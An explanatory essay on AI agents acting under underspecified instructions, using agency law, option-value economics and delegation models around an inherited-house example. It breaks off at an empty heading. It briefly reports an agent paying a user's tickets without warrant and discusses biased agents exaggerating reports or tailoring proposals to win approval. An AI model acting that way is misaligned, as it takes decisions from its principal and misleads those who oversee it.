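# Giving an AI agent broad discretion before its principal has decided what they want

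## What it means to delegate before deciding

To delegate is to hand over a task along with some of the power to carry it out. People who delegate usually know what result they want and lack the time or skill to get it. But people also delegate before they know what they want, as when a client hires a lawyer before deciding whether to fight or settle, or a company commissions a redesign before its managers agree on what is wrong with the old product. AI agents, which are mostly language models with access to tools, have made this easy. They act on somebody's behalf by sending email, moving money or editing files, and a person can start one with a single vague sentence. How much should the agent be free to do before that person has decided what they want?

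The terms "principal" and "agent" come from law. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American common law, agency arises when one person (the principal) shows assent that another (the agent) shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot consent in that sense, so the terms apply to it by analogy. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, uses "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. In the AI setting, a principal is a person or body on whose behalf an agent acts, and an agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools.

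### Authority and discretion

Authority is what the principal has permitted the agent to do. Discretion is the set of choices within that authority that the agent makes without consulting the principal. A bookkeeper who may pay any invoice but must call the owner before each payment has wide authority and almost no discretion. An agent that acts beyond its authority overreaches, which is a different failure from using its discretion badly.

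Under the American Law Institute's definition, an agent has actual authority to take an action when it reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wishes it to take that action. The agent must stay within that authority and follow lawful instructions. The principal can normally revoke the authority, though the revocation takes effect only once the agent has notice of it. These rules work well as long as the principal knows what they want. A principal who delegates before deciding may not, and then even a careful and loyal agent cannot work out what the principal wants.

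The agent instead has an underspecified instruction, one that fits several courses of action. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) call a request underspecified when its words and the other available information do not single out one sequence of actions. An instruction can therefore be underspecified for one agent but clear to another that has seen last week's messages. In their example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays the user's overdue tickets, though it could as easily have rejected the request or gone back to the user about it. She, Liang and Kang count the payment as misaligned even though it fits one reading of the instruction, because nothing in the context favoured that reading over the others.

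*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) points out that users mention the context they think will matter but cannot predict everything. In standard practice, the agent fills the gaps in their instructions with assumptions and carries on. Some developers want this, within limits. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company expects its models in agentic settings to fill in details on their own while carefully controlling real-world side effects. A user who gives a vague instruction therefore delegates the work and, according to *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), also gives up considerable authority over how the agent does it.

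Choosing how to do a task is different from choosing its purpose. The economists Debelle and Fischer made this distinction for central banks in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994). A bank with goal independence sets the final aims of monetary policy, and could decide, for example, that steady output matters more than steady prices. A bank with only instrument independence chooses the means but not the aims. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, because its contract with the government specified its goals precisely. A bank ordered to hit a given growth rate of the money stock would have neither kind of independence, apart from some technical decisions about how to hit that rate.

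Lawyers and clients divide decisions in a similar way. Under the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rules of Professional Conduct Rule 1.2* (2015), the client determines the purposes of the representation and decides whether to accept a settlement, but normally defers to the lawyer on technical and tactical matters. The official comments add that lawyers usually defer to the client on expense and harm to third persons, though both look like questions of means. A client may authorise the lawyer in advance to take specific steps without further consultation, and may revoke that permission at any time.

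A principal can leave a goal undecided without handing the decision to the agent. A client who has not yet chosen between trial and settlement has not authorised the lawyer to choose. But an agent that sets out to finish the job has to choose something, so discretion that the principal intended for methods will cover goals as well. People seem to care about this difference. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 American adults across 45 scenarios, found that respondents distinguished between how much of a task an AI should carry out and who should keep authority over it. In their written answers, they leaned towards letting the AI do substantial parts of the work while a person kept oversight, approval or the final decision.

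### Three kinds of unsettled goal

An unstated goal is one the principal has but has not expressed. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel agents, gives the example of a user who wants running shoes but does not mention a size. The user knows the size, so the agent can get it by asking a clarifying question before choosing between readings of the instruction. Some unstated goals are harder to elicit. Askell and colleagues describe background standards that people might not mention even when spelling out their final goals. A programmer who wants a bug fixed probably also wants the code to stay in the same programming language, but most programmers would not think to say so.

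An undiscovered goal is one that would suit the principal, though they do not know it yet. The user in the same shoe shop may never have heard of carbon-fibre plates, and may realise they want them only when the agent mentions a shoe that has them. Asking about their preferences would not have revealed this, because they could not have named the feature, so the agent has to show or tell them something. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) distinguishes preferences that a question can draw out from those that need examples and those that need a technical explanation first.

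A goal is unformed when there is not yet a fact about what the principal wants. Suppose a woman inherits her aunt's house in a town where she has never lived. She isn't hiding a preference about what to do with it, and she may not have one to discover. A summer in the house might make her want to keep it, and a winter of roofers' estimates might make her want to sell, but neither would reveal a wish she already had. If asked today, she will shrug or, worse, offer a polite guess. Examples and explanations will inform her, but they will also help form the preference they were meant to bring out, a process psychologists call preference construction.

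*AcCoRD* gives some idea of how poorly a remedy for unstated preferences can work for unformed ones. Five language models shopped for simulated users, and one of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also graded from 0 to 1 how well each purchase met each preference. Purchases scored between about 0.7 and 0.84 on preferences that the user held but had not mentioned, and between 0.09 and 0.30 on preferences that arose only when the agent mentioned the right feature. Part of that gap is built into the test, because the simulated user deflects general questions and reveals a preference of the second kind only when the agent brings up the exact feature. The low scores therefore reflect how seldom the agents happened to mention it. In travel booking, which had about 14 options per category compared with 1.2 million products in the shop, the best models reached about 0.65, probably because an agent reading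 out a short list will often mention the right feature by luck. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well volunteer more features, but better questions still will not draw out a preference that the user cannot name.

These tests have little bearing on unformed goals. *AcCoRD* scripts each simulated user's late-arriving preference from the start, and Saracay and colleagues give each of their simulated users a fixed target item. Both therefore model goals that exist but are undiscovered. If a goal were really unformed, there would be no hidden answer to grade the agent against.

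### The inherited house

The woman with the house tells an AI agent to "deal with it" before she has decided whether to keep it or sell it. The agent could arrange a valuation or a thorough cleaning, which would leave her position much as it was. It could also arrange a sale or a demolition, which she could never undo. A renovation falls in between, because she cannot undo it but may recover part of the cost in the price if she sells later.

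Her instruction does not even specify what kind of result she expects. *AM-Bench* (2026), a study of agents on underspecified tasks, advises users to describe the deliverable, because a diagnosis, a proposed change and an applied change are different outcomes. "Deal with it" could mean reporting on the state of the house, planning its sale, or selling it.

Several lawmakers settled this problem with a default rule long before there were AI agents. Under the French Civil Code of 1804, reproduced in Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023), a mandate in general terms covers only acts of administration, and the agent needs an express mandate to sell, mortgage or perform any other act of ownership. A newer article, reproduced in a Panthéon-Sorbonne course handout, keeps the rule but extends the general mandate to acts that conserve the property. The Government of Quebec warns that a power of attorney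 written in very broad terms may limit the representative to simple administrative acts, leaving them unable to sell a house or a car without special permission.

Louisiana has the closest parallel. Under the Louisiana Civil Code's *Art. 2994. General authority* (1997), a principal may confer authority to do "whatever is appropriate under the circumstances", which is close to an instruction to "deal with it". But under the code's *Art. 2996. Authority to alienate, acquire, encumber, or lease* (1997), the principal must expressly give the authority to sell. California has a similar rule for estates. Under section 10403 of the California Probate Code, a representative with "limited authority" may not sell or exchange real property, borrow against it, or grant anyone an option to purchase it. The ban on options matters because an option leaves the property unsold but lets someone else decide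 later whether to buy it.

If rules like these governed the woman's agent, it could have the house cleaned and valued but not sell it. Whether it could lease the house is less clear. The Government of Quebec lists signing a lease among everyday administrative tasks, while Louisiana requires express authority for one. Default rules also determine only what a vague instruction permits. The woman could add "and sell it if you think best", but she would still face the harder question of whether that was wise.

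Ordinary users seem to draw a similar line. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 university students completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. They often tolerated imperfect output, but not unauthorised action on tasks that were irreversible or visible to outsiders. The sample is small, and most of the students were new to delegating to an agent, so their tolerance may shift with experience.

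### Acting, waiting and asking

Invented numbers make the woman's problem easier to reason about. Suppose she will end up wanting to keep the house with probability 0.6 and to sell it with probability 0.4. Her agent can either sell the house now or renovate it now, which is right if she keeps it. The payoffs are in arbitrary units.

| Action today | She ends up wanting to keep (0.6) | She ends up wanting to sell (0.4) | Expected payoff |
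|---|---|---|---|
| Renovate | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Sell | −30 | 10 | −14 |

Renovating is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Selling is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 30 = −14. Selling by mistake is worse than renovating by mistake because she can still sell a house after a renovation she did not need, but she cannot get it back from a stranger who has bought it. An agent that has to guess should renovate. Selling would be the better guess only if the chance that she wants to keep the house fell below one third.

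Once her goal is known, the right action is worth 10 to her, whichever action it is. Without that knowledge, the best guess is worth 2 on average. The difference of 8 is the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before acting instead of acting on present beliefs. It is also the most delay or bother that certainty could be worth to her.

Waiting a month reduces the payoff by 2. With probability *r*, she decides what she wants during that month, and the agent then takes the right action, worth 10. With probability 1 − *r*, she is as unsure as before, and the agent falls back on renovating, worth 2. The expected payoff of waiting is therefore 10*r* + 2(1 − *r*) − 2 = 8*r*. Acting at once is worth 2, so waiting is better whenever *r* exceeds 0.25. This threshold is low because the delay subtracts only 2, while the right action is worth 8 more than renovating.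 The option value of waiting is the extra payoff it can bring by leaving the choice open until more is known.

Asking her lowers the payoff by 1, mostly because it takes her attention, and gets a true answer with probability *q*. If she has no answer, the agent guesses. Asking is therefore worth 10*q* + 2(1 − *q*) − 1, or 1 + 8*q*, which is better than acting at once when *q* exceeds one eighth.

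The agent can also ask first and wait only if she has no answer. If a month is certain to settle her mind, *r* = 1 and plain waiting is worth 8. Asking first yields 10 with probability *q* and 8 otherwise, minus 1 for asking, so it is worth 10*q* + 8(1 − *q*) − 1 = 7 + 2*q*. That beats plain waiting when *q* exceeds 0.5, because asking lowers the payoff by 1 but with probability *q* avoids a month's wait that would have lowered it by 2. If the month is less likely to settle her mind, plain waiting is worth less, and asking first is better at lower values of *q*. When *r* is 0.5, *q* only has to exceed one sixth.

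The values of *q* and *r* depend on how the woman's goal is unsettled. If she had already decided and merely forgotten to say so, *q* might be 0.9, and asking before waiting would be worth 8.8, more than any other option. If her goal is undiscovered, *q* is low and *r* depends on what she sees during the month, so an idle month may settle nothing. If it is unformed, *q* is zero because she has nothing true to report, and asking before a reliable month lowers the value from 8 to 7. The 0.6 then becomes a forecast of what she will come to want, rather than the chance that a hidden fact lies one way.

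So far the worst outcome of a question has been silence, but people who have no view will often give one anyway. Suppose she always answers, the agent always obeys, and with probability 1 − *q* she says the opposite of what she will end up wanting. A wrong answer then loses 22 on average (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10), and asking is worth 10*q* − 22(1 − *q*) − 1, or 32*q* − 23. Asking now beats acting at once only if *q* exceeds about 0.78, where one eighth was enough before. A sensible agent would do better by discounting hesitant answers, but only if it could recognize them.

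Whether to wait or ask also depends on the odds. If the aunt's letters had made it 90 per cent likely that her niece would keep the house, renovating at once would be worth 8, and the value of information would fall to 2. Waiting a month would lose exactly that much, so it would only break even if the niece were certain to decide by then. Asking her would still be worthwhile if she were more likely than not to know the answer.

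Five positions on early discretion follow from different views of these quantities, or from doubts that anyone can estimate them. The most cautious is to withhold authority until the goal is settled, on the ground that delay usually does less harm than a wrong action that nobody can reverse. The opposite position is to grant discretion at once, because waiting and asking also have drawbacks and people often find out what they want by seeing work done. Some researchers would instead build the agent to treat the goal as unknown, so that it learns from what the principal does and leaves decisions to them when it is too unsure. Those who favour asking first think that a well-chosen question takes little enough effort to come before any important choice between interpretations. Finally, an agent could start work immediately but act only in ways that keep options open. For the inherited house,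 it would order the valuation and the cleaning today and leave the sale alone.

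## The case for withholding authority until the goal is settled

The woman with the inherited house can hire an agent today and still keep the choice between living in the house and selling it. People who favour withholding authority want roughly this arrangement, in which the agent may work but anything that depends on a goal she hasn't settled waits until she settles it. Economists developed most of the argument decades ago, in work on wild land, factories and employees.

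### What an irreversible step gives up

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) first objected that studies of pollution treated uncertain damages as certain. They then considered whether to develop land when nobody knows how much people will later value it in its natural state. Claude Henry published much the same result that year.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the argument with only two periods. A landowner can develop the land in the first period, in the second or never, but cannot undo the development. At the start of the second period, the owner learns what the land is worth developed and undeveloped.

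In an invented example, developed land will be worth 7 in the second period, and developing it early adds 1. Preserved land is equally likely to turn out to be worth 12 or nothing. An analyst who works from averages would develop now, valuing that at 8 and waiting at only 7, because preserved land averages 6 and the owner would do better to develop it in the second period anyway. But an owner who waits will know what preserved land is worth before choosing. If it is worth 12, the owner leaves it alone, and if it is worthless, the owner develops it and gets 7. Waiting is therefore worth half of 12 plus half of 7, which is 9.5.

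The analyst undervalued waiting by 2.5, and that amount is the option value. If *P* is what the land will be worth preserved and *D* what it will be worth developed, then

option value = E[max(*P*, *D*)] − max(E[*P*], E[*D*])

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The first term is the average result of choosing after learning, and the second is the result of choosing on averages. The first can never be smaller, since somebody who learns the facts can always do what they would have done without them. Nor does the result depend on a dislike of risk. Ignoring what the owner will learn can make early building look better than it is, but never worse. The 8 worked out earlier for the inherited house comes from the same subtraction.

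Waiting is better than building by 1.5, not by the full option value of 2.5, because the owner who waits gives up the 1 that early development would have brought in. Economists who study business investment usually quote the net figure, treating the chance to invest like a call option on a share. The two measures differ whenever an analyst who ignores learning would have built at once, as here, although Fisher argued that they are equivalent. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the environmental measure, which is the value of learning if the land stays preserved, from the investment measure, which is the net value of preserving it. A principal needs the net measure. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the corresponding rule, which is to make an irreversible investment only when the loss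 from deferring it exceeds the value of the information gained by waiting.

The result is clearest for all-or-nothing choices, such as a sale. It can fail when the decision is how much to commit, as with a renovation budget. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later analysis, concludes that the result holds more widely than economists had recognised but fails for people who strongly resist trading benefits in one period for benefits in another.

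### Hiring early and deciding later

*A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (Simon, 1951) gives a reason to hire the agent before the woman has decided, even though option value might seem to count against it. Under a sales contract, the buyer names the task and pays for it. Under an employment contract, the worker takes a wage and agrees to do whatever the employer later picks from a certain range of tasks. Simon called that range the worker's "area of acceptance" (quoted in Aghion and Tirole, 1997, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*).

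*Complexity and Contract* (MacLeod, 2000) describes an employment contract in which the employer signs, then learns which circumstances have arisen, and then chooses a task for the worker. A wider range of permitted tasks gives the employer more flexibility but requires a higher wage, because the employer may choose something the worker finds unpleasant or difficult. If the range contains a single task, the arrangement is a sales contract. Simon showed that the employer should buy some authority when the benefit of flexibility exceeds its cost.

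Suppose the woman will need the garden replanted if she moves in or the rooms cleared if she sells, and she thinks the two are equally likely. The right job is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 2. Booking a handyman today for one of the jobs is worth 6 on average. Hiring him for the season and choosing the job in June, once she knows which she needs, is worth 10. She should hire him for the season if he charges less than 4 extra for agreeing to do either job.

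In Simon's model, the employer hires a worker first and chooses the task later. Somebody who tells an AI agent to "deal with it" also hires before deciding, but leaves the later choice to the agent. Simon's argument supports hiring early, but not handing over that choice. In his model, workers also charge more for a wider range of tasks or refuse some of them, which gives the employer a reason to keep the range small. AI agents rarely do either, so the principal has to set the limits deliberately.

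Later economists found a gap in Simon's reasoning. MacLeod proves that a sales contract for one fixed task is fully efficient if the two sides can renegotiate after they learn the facts and before the worker acts. An employer who has bought the wrong task offers to swap it for the right one on terms that leave neither side worse off. The trade-off in Simon's model then disappears, a point MacLeod repeats in *The Empirical Implications of the Grossman-Hart Model* (2014).

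That is a problem for a theory of employment, but it helps the case for withholding authority from an AI agent. A principal who can easily replace one narrow instruction with another loses little by starting narrow, and replacing an instruction to an AI agent may take one sentence. But she needs time to do it before the agent must act. MacLeod's exceptions are firefighters and surgeons, who cannot stop to renegotiate and whom, for the same reason, nobody can direct from moment to moment. Selling a house is seldom that urgent, but a burst pipe at three in the morning is, and an agent should be able to call a plumber without waiting for her to wake up.

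### The value of a longer menu

In Fisher's model the owner is waiting for facts about the land, but the woman may know all she needs about the house and still be unsure what she will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied this kind of uncertainty by asking how people choose between menus, which are sets of options from which they will later pick one.

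Somebody who already knew their own tastes would value a menu at the worth of its best item. Combining two menus would then be worth no more to them than the better of the two. Kreps allowed for people who think a menu at least as good as any part of it, and who may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. With one further condition, which is that options adding nothing to a menu also add nothing when that menu grows, he proved that such people choose as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. The value of a menu *A* is

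*V*(*A*) = the sum, over each possible future taste *s*, of the highest *U*(*x*, *s*) among the options *x* in *A*

where *U*(*x*, *s*) is what option *x* is worth under taste *s*, already weighted for how likely that taste is.

Suppose the woman may come to love the house or to want the money. Keeping the house is worth 6 if she loves it and 1 if she wants the money, while selling it is worth 0 and 5 in the same two cases. A menu that only lets her keep the house is worth 6 + 1 = 7, and one on which the house is already sold is worth 0 + 5 = 5. If both options are open, she would keep the house if she loves it and sell it if she wants the money, so the menu is worth 6 + 5 = 11. An agent that sells this week cuts the menu's value from 11 to 5, even if she would have sold in the end, because nobody can know that yet.

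The formula also implies that losing an option does no harm if the principal would never choose it. If the agent lets a guesthouse permit lapse, and she would never rather run a guesthouse than keep or sell the property, whatever her tastes turn out to be, her menu is worth exactly what it was before. The agent therefore needs to preserve only the options she might one day choose, but it has to guess which those are, and she does not know either.

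Kreps's result suits unformed goals well because the tastes need not exist yet. The person behaves as if they had a list of possible tastes, whether or not they could write one down. According to Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), Kreps later reinterpreted the model as one of unforeseen contingencies. Their version uses a richer set of choices to identify the tastes uniquely, which Kreps's could not do.

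It also allows people to prefer a shorter menu of options. A woman who expects to panic at the first roofer's bill might want an agent to rule out the sale for a year. But that restriction is hers to choose, and an agent that imposes it without being told to takes the decision away from her.

### Why instructions leave gaps

MacLeod calculated how long the instructions would be if a principal tried to hand over everything safely by covering every case. Take a job with ten tasks, where the benefit and cost of each task can be high or low. Each task has four possible states, so the job has 4 to the power of 10, a little over a million. If thinking through each combination costs one cent, the full contract costs about $10,000. With fifteen tasks it costs about $10 million, and with fifteen tasks and three levels of cost and benefit, about $2 trillion. With growth like that, having an AI system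 draft the instructions faster would not help much. The count assumes that every combination needs its own line, whereas real contracts group many cases under one rule, but MacLeod points out that this grouping prescribes the same action in situations that call for different ones.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply ideas about incomplete contracts to AI. Designers often specify what they want from a system as a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. Like a contract, it leaves things out, because nobody thinks of everything and some of what people care about is too hard to specify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in the reward are routine and largely unavoidable. They add that some gaps are deliberate. Parties who expect to know more later may prefer an incomplete contract that they plan to renegotiate,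 even if they could write a complete one now. An AI designer can likewise put off part of the specification, but then has to ask how risky it is to release the system before the specification is finished.

Residual control is economists' term for the right to decide matters that a contract does not cover. In the theory that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise, it should go to the side whose decisions on those matters affect the joint result more. If the agent's judgement matters most, the best arrangement may be to "sell the firm" to it, so that it bears the full consequences of its choices. For an AI system, the equivalent would be to give it the human's true utility function, which ranks outcomes as the human does. A principal with an unformed goal has no such ranking to hand over, so the woman could give the agent control of the house without being able to give it the utility function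 it would need to serve her.

Human agents can also rely on law and custom to supply what their contracts leave out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker paid to carry boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. An AI agent that picked up such norms could fill many gaps in its instructions without asking anyone. It would know, for example, to lock the doors of an empty house. But it could not work out from these norms whether the niece should keep the house, since a decent person could decide either way.

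### Control and revocation in agency law

Agency law gives the principal residual control without her having to bargain for it, because her control is part of what makes the relationship one of agency. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) think it is a mistake to apply these rules directly to software as if it were a person, but they use them as a list of goals to meet and harms to avoid.

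An agent's actual authority rests on its reasonable belief, at the time it acts, about what the principal wants. An instruction given in March does not authorize an act in May if the principal has since spoken against it. Even an instruction to arrange a sale may not include the power to complete it. According to Saylor Academy's *Relationships between Principal and Agent*, a broker with authority to find a buyer for land cannot sign the contract of sale.

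Open-ended commands make the limits of an agent's authority harder to find. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. The target is clear, but the user has not said which platforms the agent may use, when it must ask for consent, or whether it may hand parts of the work to other agents. A principal can therefore settle either the goal or the agent's authority without settling the other.

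In American common law, a principal can normally revoke an agent's authority even if she promised not to, though she may then owe damages for breaking the promise. Revocation protects her well against the agent's future acts, but it doesn't undo a deed the agent has already validly signed. Even after she revokes, a buyer who reasonably believes that the agent still speaks for her may be able to hold her to a new deal. A principal who hasn't made up her mind therefore has a reason to withhold the power to sell from the start. Desai and Riedl point out that software can withhold authority more firmly than law can, because an agent reaches banks and shops through interfaces that can limit what it does. If the principal never connects the agent to the account that signs documents, its views about her wishes matter less. Whether an agent accepts correction through such controls is a matter of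 corrigibility.

### When waiting is the mistake

The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), make the same argument for humankind. They propose a "long reflection," in which people who have made themselves reasonably safe from extinction and similar catastrophes spend a long period working out what sort of future is best before doing anything that would permanently commit them to one. MacAskill thinks a full version unlikely and treats it as an ideal to approximate by keeping societies varied and open to changing their moral views. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that many small choices add up to irreversible changes. Preventing them would take something like a world government with power over almost everything people do, and such a government might be the hardest thing to undo. Defenders can reply that only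 a few steps, such as the first settlement of other star systems, need to wait. That answers part of the objection, but someone would still have to stop people from taking those steps early.

Keeping a house available as an option also takes work. Pipes freeze, and a roof that needs a few tiles in October may need replacing by March. The OECD's guidance on cost–benefit analysis notes that the costs of acting and the benefits at stake can both be irreversible. With pollution, delay often does the irreversible harm, because a government can lift controls it turns out not to need but cannot bring back a lake that died while it was deciding. Option value is then a reason to act at once. The argument supports whichever step leaves more future choices open, even if that step is to act. For the house, this means giving the agent authority to heat it and mend the roof.

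Acting and waiting can both be irreversible, as when a buyer's offer expires on Friday. Option value alone does not settle that case, because each choice gives up an option. The woman could pay the buyer to extend the offer. Failing that, she has to compare the sale with what she expects to have left after refusing it, including the chance of another buyer. The deadline gives the agent no better knowledge of what she wants, but it means that waiting for her can lose the offer. If she is out of reach until Saturday, an agent without authority will in effect have refused it on her behalf.

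The woman may also never decide. Suppose that half of the people in her position have a 60 per cent chance of deciding in any given month, and the other half never decide. The chance that she decides within the first month is then 30 per cent, just above the 25 per cent needed to make waiting worthwhile with the earlier payoffs. If the month passes without a decision, the chance that she belongs to the first group falls from one half to two sevenths. Her chance of deciding in the next month is then only about 17 per cent, so she should not wait again, even though waiting the first month was the right choice. Because indecision is evidence about how useful more time will be, a sensible policy of withholding authority includes a review date.

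She does not have to know what she wants by that date. If she has looked at the likely consequences and found that she cannot rank them, she could tell the agent to choose. Because she would have decided to grant this discretion, rather than leaving the agent to infer it from a vague sentence, a person who defends withholding authority can accept it without conceding anything.

The principal may learn nothing by waiting, an objection that follows from the theory itself. Fisher states that an option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns something by waiting, so an idle month that settles nothing is a loss. The agent can use the time to get a valuation, find out what the neighbours' houses let for and book her a week in the spare room, none of which requires authority to sell. This helps less when people learn what they want only by seeing finished work, because then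 the agent has to be free to produce some.

The principal may also keep the decision in name only. Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a poorly informed principal does best to rubber-stamp the subordinate's proposal, because overruling it blindly could lead to something worse. A woman who has never lived in the town is close to that position when she reads a confident recommendation to sell the house, backed by three estimates. Desai and Riedl propose that agents explain themselves before they act as well as afterwards, so users can prevent mistakes. She could also insist on seeing the best case for keeping the house, preferably from someone other than the agent recommending the sale.

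## The case for granting discretion at once

If the woman is going to approve whatever the agent recommends, she could let it act without asking her. The argument for early discretion starts from the agent's better knowledge. Once the agent has read the surveyor's report and a year of local sales, it knows how bad the roof is and how a repair would affect the price. Any limit she sets now reflects only what she already knows. A $5,000 spending cap that seems prudent today could stop the agent from arranging $8,000 of roof work that it later finds is needed before winter.

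### Holmström's model

Economists have studied this trade-off since Bengt Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984), usually with a manager or a regulator as the agent. Only the agent knows the state, meaning the facts that determine which action is best. The two disagree somewhat about what to do, and the principal cannot pay the agent for choosing well. She can only decide which actions to permit. Unlike Simon's employer, she lets the agent choose among them.

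A wider set of permitted actions lets the agent fit its action to the facts, but also gives it more room to follow its own preferences. In many settings the best set is an interval, with a floor, a ceiling or both, and the agent chooses freely within it. *Optimal Sequential Delegation* (Kováč and Krähmer, 2013) gives price caps, budget caps and minimum wages as examples. If an agent always tends to do too much, the principal gains by forbidding the largest actions, but banning moderate ones would mainly keep the agent from using what it knows.

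*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) restates the standard version, which can be worked by hand. Let θ be the amount of repair the house needs, from 0 for none to 1 for a full renovation, with every value equally likely. The woman wants exactly θ. The agent sees θ but prefers θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Her loss is the square of the gap between the work done and θ, so an error twice as large is four times as bad.

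If the principal decides without knowing what the agent knows, her best choice is ½, and her average loss is 1/12. If she gives the agent full discretion, its choice is always *b* too high, and she loses *b*². Full discretion is therefore better when *b* is below about 0.29.

She can also set a cap. The best cap is the amount she would choose herself if she knew only that the agent had reached it. A cap of *c* binds whenever θ is above *c* − *b*, and the average θ in those cases is (*c* − *b* + 1)/2. Setting that equal to *c* gives *c* = 1 − *b*. When θ is below 1 − 2*b*, the agent overshoots by *b* as before. In the remaining cases, which have probability 2*b*, the agent does 1 − *b* and θ lies within *b* of that on either side, so her average loss is *b*²/3. Her total loss is

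*b*²(1 − 2*b*) + 2*b* × *b*²/3 = *b*² − 4*b*³/3

| Who decides | Loss if *b* = 0.1 | Loss if *b* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal, uninformed | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Agent, full discretion | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Agent, capped at 1 − *b* | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

When the bias is small, nearly all the gain comes from letting the agent decide rather than from the cap. At *b* = 0.3, full discretion is slightly worse than no discretion, but a capped agent still does much better than the principal would alone. At *b* = 0.5, the cap has fallen to ½ and the agent can do no better than the principal's uninformed guess.

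Delegation is also worth more when the state is more variable, a prediction that Anesi and Seidmann call the Uncertainty Principle. This favours granting discretion early, because a principal who has just inherited a house in an unfamiliar town is about as uncertain as she will ever be. But they also construct a case with three possible states in which greater risk makes delegation less valuable.

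They also find that the interval becomes a set with gaps when the number of possible states is finite. In court, for example, a jury too eager to reach a verdict may settle on manslaughter when the evidence of murder is unclear. The judge therefore tells the jurors to convict on the lesser charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence, which removes the easy compromise.

So far the agent has known θ exactly. Kováč and Krähmer instead assume that its information is correct with probability *p* and pure noise otherwise, and that the agent can't tell which. Discretion is then worth granting only if *b* is below *p*/2. If *b* is 0.1 and *p* is 0.5, the woman loses about 0.070 even with the best cap, which is now 0.65. Delegation therefore improves on her own guess by 0.014, less than a fifth of the 0.075 improvement when the agent knows θ exactly.

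That calculation still assumes that the agent discounts its own information correctly. If an unbiased agent treated every signal as true, it would be exactly right half the time, and the principal would lose 1/6 on average the other half. Her overall loss would be 1/12, the same as if she had guessed. The case for early discretion therefore depends on the agent both knowing more than the principal and judging correctly how reliable its information is.

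### Why not have the agent report back?

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a principal does better to delegate than to rely on the agent's reports and decide for herself, unless their conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty. If the woman asks the agent what it has found, an agent that prefers more work has a reason to exaggerate, so she discounts its reports and loses much of the detail.

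With a bias of 0.1, the most informative set of messages that the agent has no reason to misuse contains only two. The agent reports "a little" if θ is below 0.3 and "a lot" otherwise, and the principal responds with 0.15 or 0.65. At θ = 0.3 the agent would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so it gains nothing by sending the other message. The principal's average loss is 0.031, about three times what she loses by giving the agent full discretion. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the agent's messages convey no information.

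Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. That counts against having a person approve each of an AI agent's proposals. An agent that may be vetoed has reason to propose whatever it expects to be approved, and such proposals reveal less of what it knows.

If the agent reports honestly, however, the principal can choose θ herself and lose only the time it takes to read the report and decide. At a bias of 0.1, delegating to a capped agent is better only if that effort reduces her payoff by more than 0.0087. Her reason to delegate is then her limited attention, not the unreliability of the agent's reports. That may be reason enough to delegate a hundred small decisions about plumbing, but it is a weak reason to hand over the sale.

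Even with self-interested people, reports can work better than the theory predicts. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which a manager chose among three projects and only the worker knew which of four states had arisen. The manager and worker preferred the same project in three of the states and disagreed in the fourth. Under delegation, the manager would do best to allow all three projects if the chance of agreement was above 70 per cent, to exclude the project the worker would pick in a conflict if it was between about 52 and 70 per cent, and to allow only one project if it was lower.

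Managers did restrict workers more as their interests diverged. But they often kept the decision themselves and relied on workers' messages instead of delegating, which worked fairly well because workers distorted information mainly when their interests conflicted with the manager's. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that Dessein's result need not hold when the size of the conflict depends on something only the worker knows. An AI agent's principal may well be in that position, unable to tell on which tasks the agent's preferences differ from hers.

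Authority can also affect what an agent investigates. In the model of *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, published in the *American Economic Review*, an expert who will make the decision learns which action is best for itself and takes it. If the expert has to advise someone else instead, some communication problems lead it to gather information equally useful to itself and the person it advises. An agent told only to report on the house might look into rents as well as sale prices, while one free to sell might look only for a buyer.

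### Trusting an agent with every decision

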